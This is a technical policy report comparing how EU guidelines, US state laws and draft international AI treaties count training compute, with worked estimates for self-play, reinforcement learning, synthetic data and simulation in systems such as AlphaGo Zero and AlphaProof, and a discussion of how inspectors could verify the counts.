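All of this applies to the 10²⁵ test. For models without systemic risk, the Commission uses a narrower definition that includes only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and developers also use this definition for the 10²³ test. A small language model with 9 × 10²² FLOP of gradient updates and 3 × 10²³ FLOP of synthetic data generation could therefore fall below the 10²³ line, although its total under the broader definition is 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission doesn't explain what "directly" means, so it is unclear whether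 the narrower definition includes self-play.

### The Joint Research Centre study

*Training Compute Thresholds*, which Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses almost the same phrase and does include self-play. The study proposes two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs that depend on the model's current state?

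The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. The answer to the second is yes for AlphaGo Zero's self-play, because each search used the current network.

A harder case that Erben and colleagues examine is Tülu 405B's preference training, which used direct preference optimisation (DPO):

1. Tülu and a pool of other models answered a set of prompts.
2. Another model graded the answers, and the developers formed pairs of a better and a worse answer.
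3. A frozen copy of Tülu calculated how likely it was to write each answer.
4. Training adjusted Tülu's weights to favour the better answers, using the frozen copy's probabilities as a reference point.

Erben and colleagues leave out the compute that produced the prompts, answers and grades, because anyone could train a different model on them. They count the compute that produced the probabilities in the third step, because those are useful only for training Tülu.

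They also leave out the training of the models that wrote and graded the answers. Even if every company published its records, nobody could work out how much of a grader's training compute went into improving Tülu. The training of both models counts only when they train together and each depends on the other's progress, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network makes fake examples and the other tries to detect them.

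The study is less convincing on the answers that Tülu wrote itself. They depended on Tülu's state when it wrote them, so the second question seems to include them, yet the study classifies them as reusable data. It counts the same kind of text in reinforcement learning, where a model keeps generating new answers as it improves. Timing is a reasonable basis for this distinction, because OpenAI Five's games went stale within minutes, whereas a fixed set of graded answers can train many models. But a developer who generates new answers once a week would be hard to classify.

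To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. Tülu's preference training is far below that threshold but raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2, so Erben and colleagues would still let regulators ask for the details.

| Compute spent on | Commission, 10²⁵ test | Commission, 10²³ test | Joint Research Centre study |
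|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient updates | counts | counts | counts |
| Self-play and reinforcement learning samples | counts | unclear | counts |
| Private synthetic data made in advance | counts | probably excluded | excluded |
| Public synthetic data | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Training reward or teacher models | excluded | excluded | excluded unless the models train together |
| Failed experiments | excluded | excluded | excluded |

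The main disagreement is about private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 mentions synthetic data generation, which weighs against their recommendation. The Commission followed the recital.

### Can anyone trace synthetic data?

Developers object that nobody can trace the compute behind synthetic data. *Training Compute Thresholds*, which draws partly on informal discussions with AI company employees, makes a similar argument. A text file doesn't show whether a model wrote it, or which one. If the data came from another company's model, the developer has no access to the hardware that produced it. Counting the compute could also penalise a company that generates its own data, while a competitor that buys equivalent data reports nothing.

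The Commission's exemption for public data removes the hardest cases, such as web pages of unknown origin. For private data that a developer generated with its own model, the calculation needs only the model's active parameters and the number of tokens it wrote, including rejected ones. Writing 10¹² tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ FLOP

or 2% of the 10²⁵ threshold. If the developer kept only a tenth of what the model wrote, producing 10¹² usable tokens would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 20% of the threshold. Erben and colleagues themselves expect major developers to keep careful accounts of their compute because it is so expensive.

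This reply doesn't work as well for data a developer buys. The buyer knows how many tokens it received but may not know the size of the model that generated them or how many samples the seller rejected. The Commission could ask buyers to get these figures from sellers, but the guidelines don't describe a procedure for this.

A regulator would also struggle to detect a developer that left synthetic data out of its declared compute. As one check, the study proposes that regulators compare a model's test results with its declared compute and investigate models that do unusually well. This would help a little, because a model that owed much of its ability to uncounted synthetic data might stand out, but so would one with a better training method.

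### Formulas that fail when training includes search

The European Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, and suggests two ways to make one. The first is the hardware formula used throughout this report. The second works from the architecture:

training compute = forward passes during training × operations per full pass

A full pass is a forward pass plus a backward pass. The formula works for ordinary training because every forward pass leads to a backward pass. In AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, only about one forward pass in 1,500 did. The search needed roughly 9.8 × 10¹² forward passes of 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP each, but the formula charges each one at the full-pass rate of 10¹¹:

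9.8 × 10¹² × 10¹¹ = 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The true total is about a third of that, 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The sentence that introduces the formula in the guidelines refers to the number of full passes instead of forward passes. Read that way, the formula leaves out the compute spent on search and gives 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 500 times too low. A correct estimate has to count forward-only passes and full passes separately.

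For language models, the Commission also offers the shortcut 6 × parameters × training tokens, which leaves out generation. In the Commission's example of 100 samples, the shortcut gives 60 units instead of 260. The forward-pass formula gives 660, because it counts all 110 passes (100 to generate and 10 to train) at the full training rate. Neither estimate is close to being within the 30% margin. Developers don't have to use these formulas, and a careful one would calculate generation and training separately and add them. But all eight of the Commission's worked examples are simple training runs with no term for data generation, so a developer copying them would probably leave it out.

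The Joint Research Centre study by Erben and colleagues has a related problem. It recommends making one estimate from the hardware and one from the parameters and reporting their geometric mean, although an annex recommends the harmonic mean instead. For AlphaGo Zero, the hardware estimate would include the search and come to about 3.3 × 10²³ operations, while a simple count of training passes gives 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The geometric mean is 1.4 × 10²² and the harmonic mean is 1.3 × 10²¹, and neither corresponds to any compute that DeepMind used. Erben and colleagues would treat such a large gap as a warning sign and ask for a more detailed calculation, which is better than averaging the two estimates.

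A 30% margin is also unrealistic for simulation on ordinary processors, where just converting core-hours to operations can introduce an error of a factor of four or five. For synthetic data, the Commission mentions only forward passes, which a physics simulator or game engine doesn't have. The general rule about contributions to capabilities would presumably cover a simulator that produced data for a general-purpose model, but the guidelines contain no example.

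### The generation share in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a language model writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. This is similar to self-play without the tree search. If the model trains once on every token it writes, generation uses one-third as many operations as training, or a quarter of the total. If a frozen copy of the model also scores every token, as in Tülu's training, forward-only passes make up 40% of the total.

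Generation takes a larger share of the operations when developers discard some of the answers. DAPO, a method that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, drops every problem that the model got right every time or wrong every time, because training relies on comparing right answers with wrong ones. If developers kept only one answer in ten, generation would take 77% of the operations.

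Generation accounts for a much larger share of the running time than of the arithmetic. It takes about 80% of the running time, according to the documentation for OpenRLHF, an open-source training library. A language model writes one token after another, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If generation does a third as much arithmetic as training but takes four times as long, the chips run at a twelfth of their training speed during generation. A developer who applied the training utilisation to the whole period would then overestimate the total compute by a factor of almost four. The Commission's hardware formula avoids this error only if the developer measures average utilisation across both generation and training.

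How much generation adds to a model's total depends on the size of the reinforcement learning stage. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, used about 20% of its compute after pre-training. DeepSeek's own *Nature* paper on R1, from September 2025, suggests a smaller share. It reports 147,000 GPU-hours for the reasoning training and 2.8 million for the base model, which puts the reasoning training at about 5% of the combined hours. If generation was a quarter of the operations in this stage, it was about 5% of R1's total on the first estimate and about 1% on the second. Both are well within the Commission's 30% margin.

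Generation may take a larger share of compute in newer models. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it described the model's reinforcement learning as running "at pretraining scale". If that stage took half of all operations, generation would be 12.5% of the total with every answer kept for training, and 38% with one in ten kept. Both shares are far below AlphaGo Zero's, which was over 99%, but counting generation could still put a model near a threshold over the limit.

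### American definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for AI models and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. For these thresholds, the order referred only to the computing power used to train a model and did not specify whether this included generating the data. It also required companies to report computing clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

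The biological threshold was the only one of these low enough for existing specialized models to reach. AlphaFold 2's final training, estimated above at 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and ESMFold's language model, at 1.8 × 10²², would both have been below it. ESM3, a larger protein language model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP and would have been above it. AlphaFold 2 would have remained far below the threshold even if the alignment search and the first network were counted.

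California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a chess program is exempt here too. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The compute a model uses to generate answers during reinforcement learning probably counts, because generating them is part of that process. The law doesn't mention synthetic data prepared before training, and it only lists things that the total must include, so a regulator could argue either way about the compute used to generate that data.

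Both the executive order and SB 53 count "integer or floating-point operations". This wording would include the 8-bit integer arithmetic that produced AlphaZero's games, whereas a literal count of floating-point operations would miss it. The European Commission tells developers to count operations equally at every floating-point precision but doesn't address integers.

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 also required a model's compute to have cost more than $100 million. It set a lower limit of $5 million for models trained to imitate such a model, a process called distillation, so nobody would have had to decide how much of the teacher model's training compute to add to the new model's total. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's wording, and it takes effect in January 2027.

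## Draft treaties: what counts as a training run and what inspectors could measure

No treaty that limits the compute used for AI is in force. The closest thing to a negotiation is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China, named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that it would meet by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents through a direct channel. The published plans mention no limits on compute. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that Bessent's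 remarks on 10 November did not make clear whether the channel was working yet.

Several research groups have nevertheless drafted agreements. One of the most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote out its articles in full, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist and describe its numbers as guesses. They would begin with transparency measures. An incident channel would be a small one.

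### Self-play and stored data in the MIRI draft

Under the draft, governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. The run could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, meaning further training of a finished model. Scher and colleagues intend this limit for models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 such models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

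The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play" as examples. The search behind each self-play move therefore very probably counts. A developer could argue that only the weight updates optimize anything, but the definition already covers gradient-based updates, so there would then be little reason to list self-play.

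Counting search compute makes the limits much stricter for self-play programs. With a generation ratio of 500, a developer could use only about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for gradient updates before having to report the run, and about 2 × 10²¹ before the run reached the ban.

Data generation appears in a different definition, "methods used to create frontier models", along with architectures, optimizers and training algorithms. Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, so inspectors could reject a data generation method. But the compute for generating data in advance doesn't seem to count toward a run's total, because that process doesn't optimize any parameters.

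Suppose two developers each use 5 × 10²¹ FLOP on gradient updates and 5 × 10²³ on simulation. The first runs the simulator inside a reinforcement learning loop, so its training run counts as about 5 × 10²³ FLOP and needs approval. The second runs all its simulations beforehand and trains on the stored results, so its training run counts as 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below even the reporting threshold.

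The Joint Research Centre study would separate these cases by whether the data depends on the model's current state. The draft has no such test, so inspectors would have to decide whether data that a developer regenerates weekly with the latest model is part of the run.

The draft also counts large searches for good training settings, in which a developer trains many versions of a model and keeps the best. If inspectors treat such a search as one run, twenty trials of 10²¹ FLOP each total 2 × 10²² FLOP, and the search needs approval.

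The duty to submit all training data in advance is hard to apply to self-play, which generates its data during training. Inspectors would have to judge the code that generates it. They could approve a set of small changes beforehand, but larger ones, such as those OpenAI's Dota team kept making during training, would presumably need a new decision.

Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits partly because they prevent disputes over wording, and cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The comparison is weaker than it looks because seismometers in another country can estimate the size of an explosion, whereas the FLOP total of a self-play program can change several hundredfold depending on what the definition counts.

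MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has unresolved ambiguities. The agreement uses FLOP counts because developers can estimate them before training and outsiders can check them by monitoring chips. The paper says it would be better to limit a model's abilities directly, but nobody can measure those until the model exists.

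### Counting different number formats

The draft counts a run's operations both in the format the chips used and as converted to 16-bit floating point, then uses the higher count. A run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations might equal only 7.5 × 10²³ 16-bit operations, but the ban still applies because the first figure is higher. Using a shorter format therefore doesn't lower a run's count. The definition refers to "mathematical operations", which presumably includes integer arithmetic.

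The draft counts operations in longer number formats as more than one, which matters for simulation, but it doesn't specify how to convert them. For chip capacity, Scher and colleagues multiply speed by the number of bits. By that method, one 64-bit operation would equal four 16-bit ones. If the conversion used actual speeds on the average GPU from 2021, it would equal about 35.

If a simulator inside a training loop performs 10²¹ 64-bit operations, converting them by bit length gives 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the reporting line. Converting them by speed gives 3.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is above it. Both conversions are reasonable measures of how much hardware the simulator used, but neither is a good guide to how much the model learned from it.

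### Exceptions for narrow uses

Unlike the European rules for general-purpose models, the draft's training limits do not automatically exempt specialized systems. The draft defines AI as any computer system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. Scher and colleagues admit that this definition may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers or image recognition.

The agreement's technical body could authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. The United States or China could veto any exception. An exception could allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or make approval the default for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

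A separate article restricts research that would advance general AI, but allows work on drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The limits on training still apply to this work, so a drug-discovery model trained with 3 × 10²² FLOP would need approval unless an exception covered it.

Games aren't on either list. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is also presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and that would include the developer of a self-play chess program above 10²⁴ FLOP. The director might well grant an exception for chess, but the developer would have to get it before starting.

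### Registering every supercomputer

Inspectors can check training runs only if they know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. It would register the chips' location, type, number and network connections, and update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

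Scher and colleagues chose a size of 16 H100s so that smaller clusters would be too slow for a prohibited run. With 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

The draft requires any cluster above a capacity limit to be registered, whatever it is used for, and the examples it gives of such clusters include "every supercomputer". A centre that only runs chemistry simulations would therefore have to register. The draft allows different checks for facilities that are unlikely to do AI work or are sensitive for national security.

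It is less clear whether the rule covers clusters of ordinary processors. The article on registration refers to AI chips, but the definition of a cluster refers to chips in general, and the commentary includes any chips that could be configured to train or run AI. If CPU cores each peak at 4.8 × 10¹⁰ 64-bit operations per second, about 82,000 of them equal 16 H100s when adjusted for bit length, or about 330,000 without that adjustment. Both numbers are higher than the roughly 50,000 cores that ran AlphaStar's games.

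### Adding the teacher model and the fine-tuning data

Anthony Aguirre's accounting in *Keep the Future Human* largely does not depend on where a training run begins. Its "compute causal graph" covers everything that could have affected the result, so a simulation counts whether it ran inside the training loop or years earlier, and whether it ran on GPUs or CPUs.

For a fine-tuned model, the total is the compute for the original model, the fine-tuning and the preparation of the fine-tuning data. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, generating and filtering the new data took 2 × 10²⁴, and the fine-tuning took 10²³. The total is 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the level at which Aguirre would require a report. Without the data preparation, the total would be 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below that level.

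For a distilled model, the total includes training the teacher. A small model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the outputs of a 10²⁶ FLOP teacher counts as 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If ten small models learn from the same teacher, each total includes the teacher's full 10²⁶ FLOP, so the same compute is counted repeatedly, as with OMol25. Under the MIRI draft, the teacher and each student would be separate training runs.

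Aguirre leaves out trial models that people discard using their own judgement. If a program compares the trials and picks the winner automatically, the comparison affects the final model, and the graph seems to include all of them. The graph also stops where a person has significantly changed an input, but Aguirre doesn't specify how much editing is significant. For a large synthetic dataset, that threshold could determine whether almost all of the compute counts.

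| Compute spent on | MIRI draft | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient updates | counts | counts |
| Self-play and reinforcement learning samples | very probably counts | counts |
| Data generated in advance, private or public | apparently excluded | counts |
| Training a teacher model | separate run | counts |
| Discarded trials | large settings searches count | excluded if a person discards them |
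| Search at the time of use | excluded | counts towards each output |

Aguirre's compute limits would apply to narrow systems too, but he would regulate them more lightly in other ways. His safety rules depend on whether a system is highly autonomous, general or intelligent. A system with two of these three properties would need registration before training and a safety case before release. He gives AlphaFold as an example of a system that isn't general, but classes the game program MuZero as both general and intelligent.

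### Thresholds and speed limits in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four focus on verification and leave the thresholds open. The other four are the MIRI draft, *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), and the plan for a "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025).

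| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP/s) | Monitoring or licensing above (FLOP) | Monitoring or licensing above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training | – | 10²² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – | – |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ |

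*A Narrow Path* would also require a licence for post-training that makes a model more capable, whatever its compute.

The proposed limits on total compute differ by a factor of 1,000, but for a self-play program the counting rule can matter almost as much. With a generation ratio of 500, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on gradient updates alone would allow about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, about half the 10²⁷ limit in the most permissive proposals.

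The speed limits don't all measure the same thing. The MIRI figure is the capacity of a cluster. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies to a model in use, and limits the compute that goes into its next output divided by the time since the last one. For a model running steadily, this rate is roughly the speed of the machines it runs on, so the cap is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at full speed.

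A speed limit also covers search at the time of use, but a slower system could do the same search over a longer period. Aguirre's main text also limits total compute, applying the 10²⁷ FLOP limit to everything behind an output, including training. On that reading, a system trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could search at the maximum speed for 58 days before reaching the limit. The appendices apply the same number only to training, so there might be no limit on the total compute used for search.

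Scher and colleagues place no limits on the use of AI models because they think such limits would need more intrusive monitoring, and because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to substantially speed up the development of superintelligence. They would, however, allow limits on chip speed to help inspectors tell use from training.

Al Ramiah and colleagues consider FLOP and FLOP/s the clearest triggers for a pause. They would keep other measures, such as memory speed and bandwidth between chips, for closer investigation because these are more complex and variable. Thresholds would have to change as training methods improve. They suggest that experts run a broad set of tests and adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given score with less compute than before.

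That method depends on counting data generation consistently. Suppose one model needs 10²⁴ FLOP of gradient updates, and a later one reaches the same score with 5 × 10²³ FLOP of updates and 5 × 10²³ FLOP of data generation. The total hasn't changed, but a panel that counted only the updates would conclude that the required compute had halved, and might halve the threshold.

### What chip records and repeated calculations can show

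Records of chip activity give a total number of operations that doesn't depend on the definition of training. If 1,000 H100s average 40% of their 16-bit peak for 30 days, they perform about 10²⁴ operations. But how the MIRI draft treats those operations depends on what they were used for. A single training run of that size would reach the threshold for the ban, twenty runs of 5 × 10²² FLOP would each need approval, and answering users' questions would need no approval.

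This is a particular problem for Aguirre's proposal. The companies that operate the hardware would report its total computation to a national agency, and later to an international one as well. Oversight could rely on these totals alone, without access to data or models. But a causal graph also has to show which computation contributed to which model, and hardware totals don't include that information. Developers would at first supply good-faith estimates every quarter, and later would have to attach cryptographically certified totals to each output.

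Inspectors can get some idea of what kind of work chips are doing by measuring power, heat and network traffic. Large training runs need fast connections between chips because the chips constantly exchange results. Running a finished model needs much less bandwidth, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slower connections could restrict chips to running existing models.

Self-play games and sampled answers also consist mostly of forward passes, and each game can run on one or a few chips. Much of a self-play run would therefore produce network traffic similar to that of ordinary use, although the draft's definition counts it as training. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need to know how the results were used.

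Declared workloads can link the hardware total to particular programs. The operator of a cluster states which programs ran, on which chips and with what data, and inspectors compare the sum of the declared work with the hardware total. If the chips performed 10²³ operations and the declared work accounts for 6 × 10²², inspectors can ask about the remaining 4 × 10²². Small differences mean little, because estimates of this kind are often wrong by tens of per cent.

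Inspectors can then check the declarations by repeating samples of the work. For gradient updates, they load a saved copy of the weights, train on the declared data and check that the result matches the next saved copy, allowing for rounding. They can repeat self-play games in the same way if the developer keeps the random numbers the program used. Inspectors could also count the forward passes in a sample of games to find k in the formula R ≈ k / (3r), and use it to check the developer's generation ratio.

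Repeating a small sample can be enough. If 5% of the declared segments are false and inspectors repeat 60 chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one false segment is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

But repeating even 1% of a 10²⁴ FLOP run takes 10²² FLOP, about a week on 16 H100s. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include repeating declared workloads, and two include limits on chip speed or number format.

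The results of a search usually don't show how much compute it took. Lean can check a proof without any record of the failed attempts, and a list of Go moves doesn't show how many positions the program evaluated. Inspectors would therefore need records made while the search was running.

Limits on number format could help separate 64-bit simulation from 16-bit network training on the same machines. The separation would be imperfect because part of UMA's training and many GPU physics simulators use 32-bit arithmetic.

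None of these checks on AI chips would record a simulator running on ordinary processors. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to specialized AI chips and leave open whether CPUs and consumer graphics cards could also be used to break an agreement. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run is not limited to AI chips, so a game engine inside the training loop should count even if it runs entirely on CPUs.

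Scher and colleagues also want countries to avoid housing AI chips with other computers, except for supporting equipment, because mixed facilities are harder to verify. In a training run that uses a CPU simulator, the AI chips and CPUs must exchange data constantly. They acknowledge in the commentary that separating the two may be more inconvenient than monitoring them together.

Even with complete CPU records showing the exact number of core-hours, inspectors couldn't tell which side of the draft's reporting threshold the simulation was on unless they also measured how many operations each core performed. With the mid-range conversion, 200 million core-hours come to 10²² FLOP, exactly the threshold. The low and high conversions give 1.8 × 10²¹ and 3.4 × 10²² FLOP.

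## The same systems under five counting rules

AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run used between 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and about 550 times that amount, depending on the counting rule. For AlphaFold 2, the broadest rule gives only twice the total of the narrowest. The table below applies five rules to five systems. The narrowest rule counts only gradient updates. The other four are the two-question test in the Joint Research Centre's study *Training Compute Thresholds*, the European Commission's (2025) method for its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, the rule in the MIRI draft agreement, and Anthony Aguirre's accounting in *Keep the Future Human*.

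DPA4-Pro represents the models trained on Open Molecules 2025, because its developers report training it on that dataset alone. All totals are in operations.

| System | Gradient updates only | Joint Research Centre test | Commission method | MIRI draft | Aguirre's accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10²³ (self-play search counts) | 3.3 × 10²³ (search counts) | 3.3 × 10²³ (search very probably counts) | 3.5 × 10²³ (test games count too) |
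| OpenAI Five | 6.7 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²³ (games count) | 0.9–1.1 × 10²³ (game engine unclear) | 1.1 × 10²³ (games very probably count) | 1.1 × 10²³ (games count) |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²¹ (stored data excluded) | 2.7–3.0 × 10²¹ (predictions count, alignments unclear) | 2.6 × 10²¹ (first network is a separate run) | 5.6 × 10²¹ (first network and data count) |
| DPA4-Pro | at most 1.3 × 10²² | at most 1.3 × 10²² (reusable data excluded) | at most 1.3 × 10²² (public data excluded) | at most 1.3 × 10²² (earlier simulation apparently excluded) | about 2.5 × 10²³ (simulation counts) |
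| AlphaProof, before testing | 1.5 × 10²³ | 0.8–2.7 × 10²⁴ (search counts, translation excluded) | 1.6–5.8 × 10²⁴ (search and translation count) | 0.8–2.7 × 10²⁴ (search very probably counts) | over 1.6 × 10²⁴ (Gemini's training counts too) |

Most entries add up estimates from the earlier sections. For OpenAI Five, the forward passes are a third of the updates, and the game engine has the same share as in Rerun, the second training run. AlphaProof's narrow total includes its initial training on code and text. Its other totals are ranges because DeepMind reported chip time for the search, and nobody outside knows the utilisation. At 40%, the main training phase comes to

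80,000 TPU-days × 86,400 seconds × 9.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 40% ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and at 10% it comes to 6.4 × 10²³. The 100,000 TPU-days of translation add between 8 × 10²³ and 3.2 × 10²⁴. The Commission's total includes them on the assumption that the translated problems aren't public.

It is unclear whether the Commission's method counts the compute used to make AlphaFold 2's alignments. The alignments consist of real protein sequences, so the rule on synthetic data doesn't cover them, but the general rule on compute that contributes to a model's abilities might. The Joint Research Centre study is ambiguous about AlphaFold 2's predicted structures. It counts training on a teacher model's "soft labels" (probabilities instead of final answers) but excludes reusable data made by another model. Counting the predictions would raise the total by less than 10%.

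The Commission's rules would not cover any of the five systems, so the Commission's column shows only what its counting method would give. AlphaProof comes closest to being covered. Its Lean proofs are computer code, which the guidelines treat as text, and its gradient updates took 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so it would meet the Commission's basic criterion for a general-purpose model. It would be excluded only because proving theorems is a narrow task.

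### AlphaGo Zero against the MIRI thresholds

The MIRI draft requires approval and monitoring at 10²² FLOP and imposes a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero's gradient updates alone come to about a sixteenth of the lower threshold. With search included, the total is 33 times the lower threshold and a third of the upper one.

At a steady rate, the run would have passed the monitoring threshold after about 29 hours. It would have reached the ban threshold after about 120 days, but it lasted only 40. If only gradient updates counted, DeepMind could have trained for over 600 days before needing approval.

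The uncertainty in the search estimate doesn't change the result. If games averaged 146 moves and reusing the search tree saved half the work, the total would be 1.1 × 10²³. If they averaged 262 moves with no such saving, it would be 4.1 × 10²³. Both totals are between the two thresholds.

A better Go program could still fall below the monitoring threshold. KataGo, which beat a close copy of AlphaGo Zero's successor, used about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations in total. For Go programs, crossing the threshold reflects the developer's resources and methods more than how well the program plays.

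AlphaProof is a harder case because its range of 0.8–2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP includes the threshold for the ban. An inspector would need to know how busy the chips were during the search to say whether the run was legal. The result would be clearer under the separate post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. If a developer put a model that predates the agreement through AlphaProof's main training phase, the updates alone would take 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is within the limit. With search included, the total would be 6 to 25 times the limit.

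If DPA4-Pro ran at 40% utilisation, its updates used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, just above the monitoring threshold, but at less than about 31% they would be under it. The first stage of UMA-M, a similar kind of model, ran at less than 1% utilisation, so DPA4-Pro is probably well below the threshold.

Other proposed thresholds would separate these systems differently. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists proposed thresholds for strict oversight that range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. AlphaFold 2 would exceed 10²¹ FLOP even if only its gradient updates counted, while AlphaGo Zero would exceed it only if its search counted too. One proposal would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero would have exceeded that limit under a broad count.

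### What 8-bit and 64-bit operations change

AlphaGo Zero's search very probably ran on chips that multiply 8-bit integers. Because the MIRI draft uses the higher of its two counts, the total stays at 3.3 × 10²³. If inspectors used only the 16-bit count and counted each 8-bit operation as half, the total would be about 1.7 × 10²³, and the run would still need approval.

Counting only floating-point operations would bring the total back to about 6 × 10²⁰, below the monitoring threshold. The draft's wording avoids this, but the European Commission's leaves open whether integer operations count, which changes AlphaGo Zero's total by a factor of about 500.

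With 64-bit simulation, the method of conversion matters most. The OMol25 calculations took about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Because their results are stored as data, they don't seem to count under the MIRI draft. But suppose a developer ran the same calculations inside a training loop. Counting each 64-bit operation as four 16-bit ones would give 9.6 × 10²³, just below the ban's threshold. Counting each as 35, as a conversion by speed suggests, would give 8.4 × 10²⁴, far above it.

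The conversion from core-hours is just as uncertain. With the high estimate, OMol25 took 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations and would exceed the limit without any adjustment for format. With the low estimate and a factor of four, it would come to only 2.4 × 10²³.

### Reusable data, ordinary processors and timing

The five rules give the most different totals for systems that depend on large amounts of reusable data. For AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five, which learned from their own games, the four broader rules give totals within about 20% of each other. For DPA4-Pro, the simulation took at least 18 times as many operations as the updates, and only Aguirre's accounting includes the simulation. AlphaFold 2's alignments and predictions are also reusable, but they took so few operations that excluding them barely changes the total.

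AlphaProof uses both kinds of data. The translated problems could train any prover, so the Joint Research Centre test excludes them. A finished proof is also reusable, because Lean can verify it regardless of which system found it. But the search that produced the proof depended on the network at that stage of training, and most of the failed attempts left nothing reusable. It is therefore reasonable to count the search, even though the proofs it finds have lasting value.

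Most of these rules don't distinguish between CPUs and AI chips. The Commission's hardware formula, for instance, covers "GPUs or other hardware units". Yet counting CPU work often adds little to the total. The game engine contributes about 17% of OpenAI Five's operations, and the alignments would add about 8% to AlphaFold 2's narrow total. But the CPUs that ran OpenAI Five's games cost as much as the GPUs that updated its weights, and AlphaFold 2's alignments probably cost more than its final training, so even a broad FLOP count understates how expensive CPU work is. AlphaProof's published chip time covers only TPUs, so its totals leave out the processors that ran Lean.

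Timing matters most under the MIRI draft, which apparently leaves out OMol25's simulations, AlphaFold 2's alignments and AlphaProof's translations because they were produced before the training that used them.

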